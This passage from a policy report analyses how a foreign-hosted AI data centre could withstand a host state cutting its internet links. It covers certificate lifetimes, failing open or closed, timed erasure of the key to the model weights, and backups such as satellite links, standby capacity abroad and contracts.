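Clock drift is a minor problem by comparison. An ordinary computer clock might gain or lose 1.7 seconds a day (20 parts per million), so after 86 days it would be about two and a half minutes off. That could break login codes that change every 30 seconds but would rarely affect a certificate. A clock server inside the building can keep the machines in agreement with each other, even if they all drift from the true time.

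#### Public certificates

The maximum lifetime of public certificates, now 200 days, will fall in two steps to 47 days by March 2029, and many certificates already have shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days by default, with an optional six-day version, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default will fall to 64 days in 2027 and 45 days in 2028.

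A certificate is usually partway through its lifetime when a cut begins. If the operator renews after two thirds of the lifetime *L*, the time left is between *L*/3 and *L*, which is 30 to 90 days for a 90-day certificate and 15 to 45 days for a 45-day one. A shutdown as long as Iran's second would always outlast the 45-day certificate, and would outlast the 90-day one more than nine times in ten.

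The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the schedule, passed with no votes against it. It argues that revocation often fails to protect users, whereas programs enforce expiry dates very reliably. This is a good reason for websites to use short certificate lifetimes, but shorter lifetimes also mean that a state that cuts the line does not have to wait as long before customers' programs reject the facility's certificates.

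#### Private certificates

The Forum's limits don't apply to the operator's private CA, which could issue certificates valid for a year or longer. A certificate's lifetime then determines both how long the facility can run without contact and how long a stolen certificate works if the carrier blocks the message revoking it.

The operator can set certificate lifetimes according to use. Certificates that servers use only with one another inside the building can reasonably last a year, provided the outside gateway rejects them. A certificate that admits an administrator from outside should still last only a day or two. Nobody outside could use it during a complete cut anyway.

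A renewed certificate is a few kilobytes and contains no secret, so an employee could bring a year's worth into the country on a memory stick. The servers keep their private keys, and staff only have to load the new certificates. This also works for public certificates, as long as the operator can still prove control of the domain from the United States.

### Failing open and failing closed

A system *fails open* if it continues when it can't complete a security check, and *fails closed* if it stops. Many programs fail open when they check whether a certificate has been revoked. If they get no reply from the CA's status server, they accept the certificate, because otherwise every fault at that server would make websites unreachable. A carrier can therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by dropping the reply.

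Failing closed prevents this, but if the facility's programs require fresh revocation data, the carrier can stop them by blocking a few small messages. The line will still look healthy, so the operator may lose days looking for a software fault.

For the example facility, encryption and identity checks should fail closed, because accepting an impostor could expose the weights permanently, while an outage ends when the connection returns. Software updates and clock synchronisation can fail open with an alarm, though servers may then run for weeks with known flaws or slightly wrong clocks.

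The key that decrypts the weights needs an intermediate time limit. The operator could have each server erase the key after 14 days without contact. This protects against a state that cuts the connection before sending in soldiers, but the servers would still hold the key for those two weeks. A shorter limit reduces that danger but lets a shorter block stop the service. The server also has to measure the 14 days with a clock that nobody can set back over the network.

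Recovery from such an erasure is fairly quick because the encrypted weights stay on the facility's disks, so the operator doesn't have to send terabytes of data. Once the tunnel works again, each server passes its hardware check and receives a new copy of the key.

### Backups and whether the host state can withdraw them

#### Several carriers

The host state can order every carrier to disconnect the facility, however many the operator hires. In Iran's January shutdown, the number of visible addresses fell by 98.7 percent at state telecommunications companies, 95.5 percent at commercial providers and 94.4 percent at mobile companies, according to Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka. The companies were separate businesses, but they depended on the same gateway.

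Iran has a second gateway, a university network called IPM with its own connection abroad. Madory reports that it came back for several hours on 9 January, while TIC's traffic was still blocked. A facility with access to both might have exchanged some urgent messages then, but it could not have relied on this because the government controls IPM too.

#### A satellite link

The state can refuse or cancel a satellite licence, but it can't always stop the signal. Starlink has worked in Iran for more than three years without a licence. Norway and the United States share responsibility for Starlink's registration, and in November 2025 a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, urged Norway to make the company disable its terminals in Iran. The service continued. Iran has also jammed the service in some cities and passed a law that treats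 its use as espionage, punishable by death.

Smuggled terminals can help people who can hide them. But a foreign company with a known address and local employees can't run an illegal dish on its roof for long, and it shouldn't ask its staff to take that risk. A licensed link is still worth having against a partial block. Even a slow link can carry certificates, revocation messages and clock signals, which removes several of the time limits in the table.

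#### Standby capacity abroad

The host state can't cut off chips in another country. If the operator keeps a copy of the model running on such chips, it can move foreign customers there within minutes by changing its American DNS records. This backup weakens the state's leverage more than any other, because the operator can refuse the state's terms without losing the whole service.

The drawback is cost. A full replacement would take another 200 megawatts of chips, which would sit idle most of the time unless the operator found other work for them. A cheaper plan is to use capacity that normally trains models or handles work that can wait, and switch it to serving important customers in an emergency. Neither plan helps customers inside the host state during a national shutdown, because they can't reach the foreign site either.

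#### Contracts and diplomacy

A contract can require the host state to keep connections uninterrupted and set compensation for a breach. The state can still break the contract or invoke an emergency clause, and arbitrators may take years to award damages. If the state agrees, the operator can make a breach more expensive by having some of the state's money held at a bank abroad as security.

The operator's home government can add diplomatic pressure, for example by threatening to stop exports of the replacement chips the facility will eventually need. Such a threat depends on relations between the two governments, and a crisis serious enough for the host state to cut the facility off may already have damaged them. An international ruling may not help much, since the board that ruled against Starlink has no direct power to enforce its decisions.
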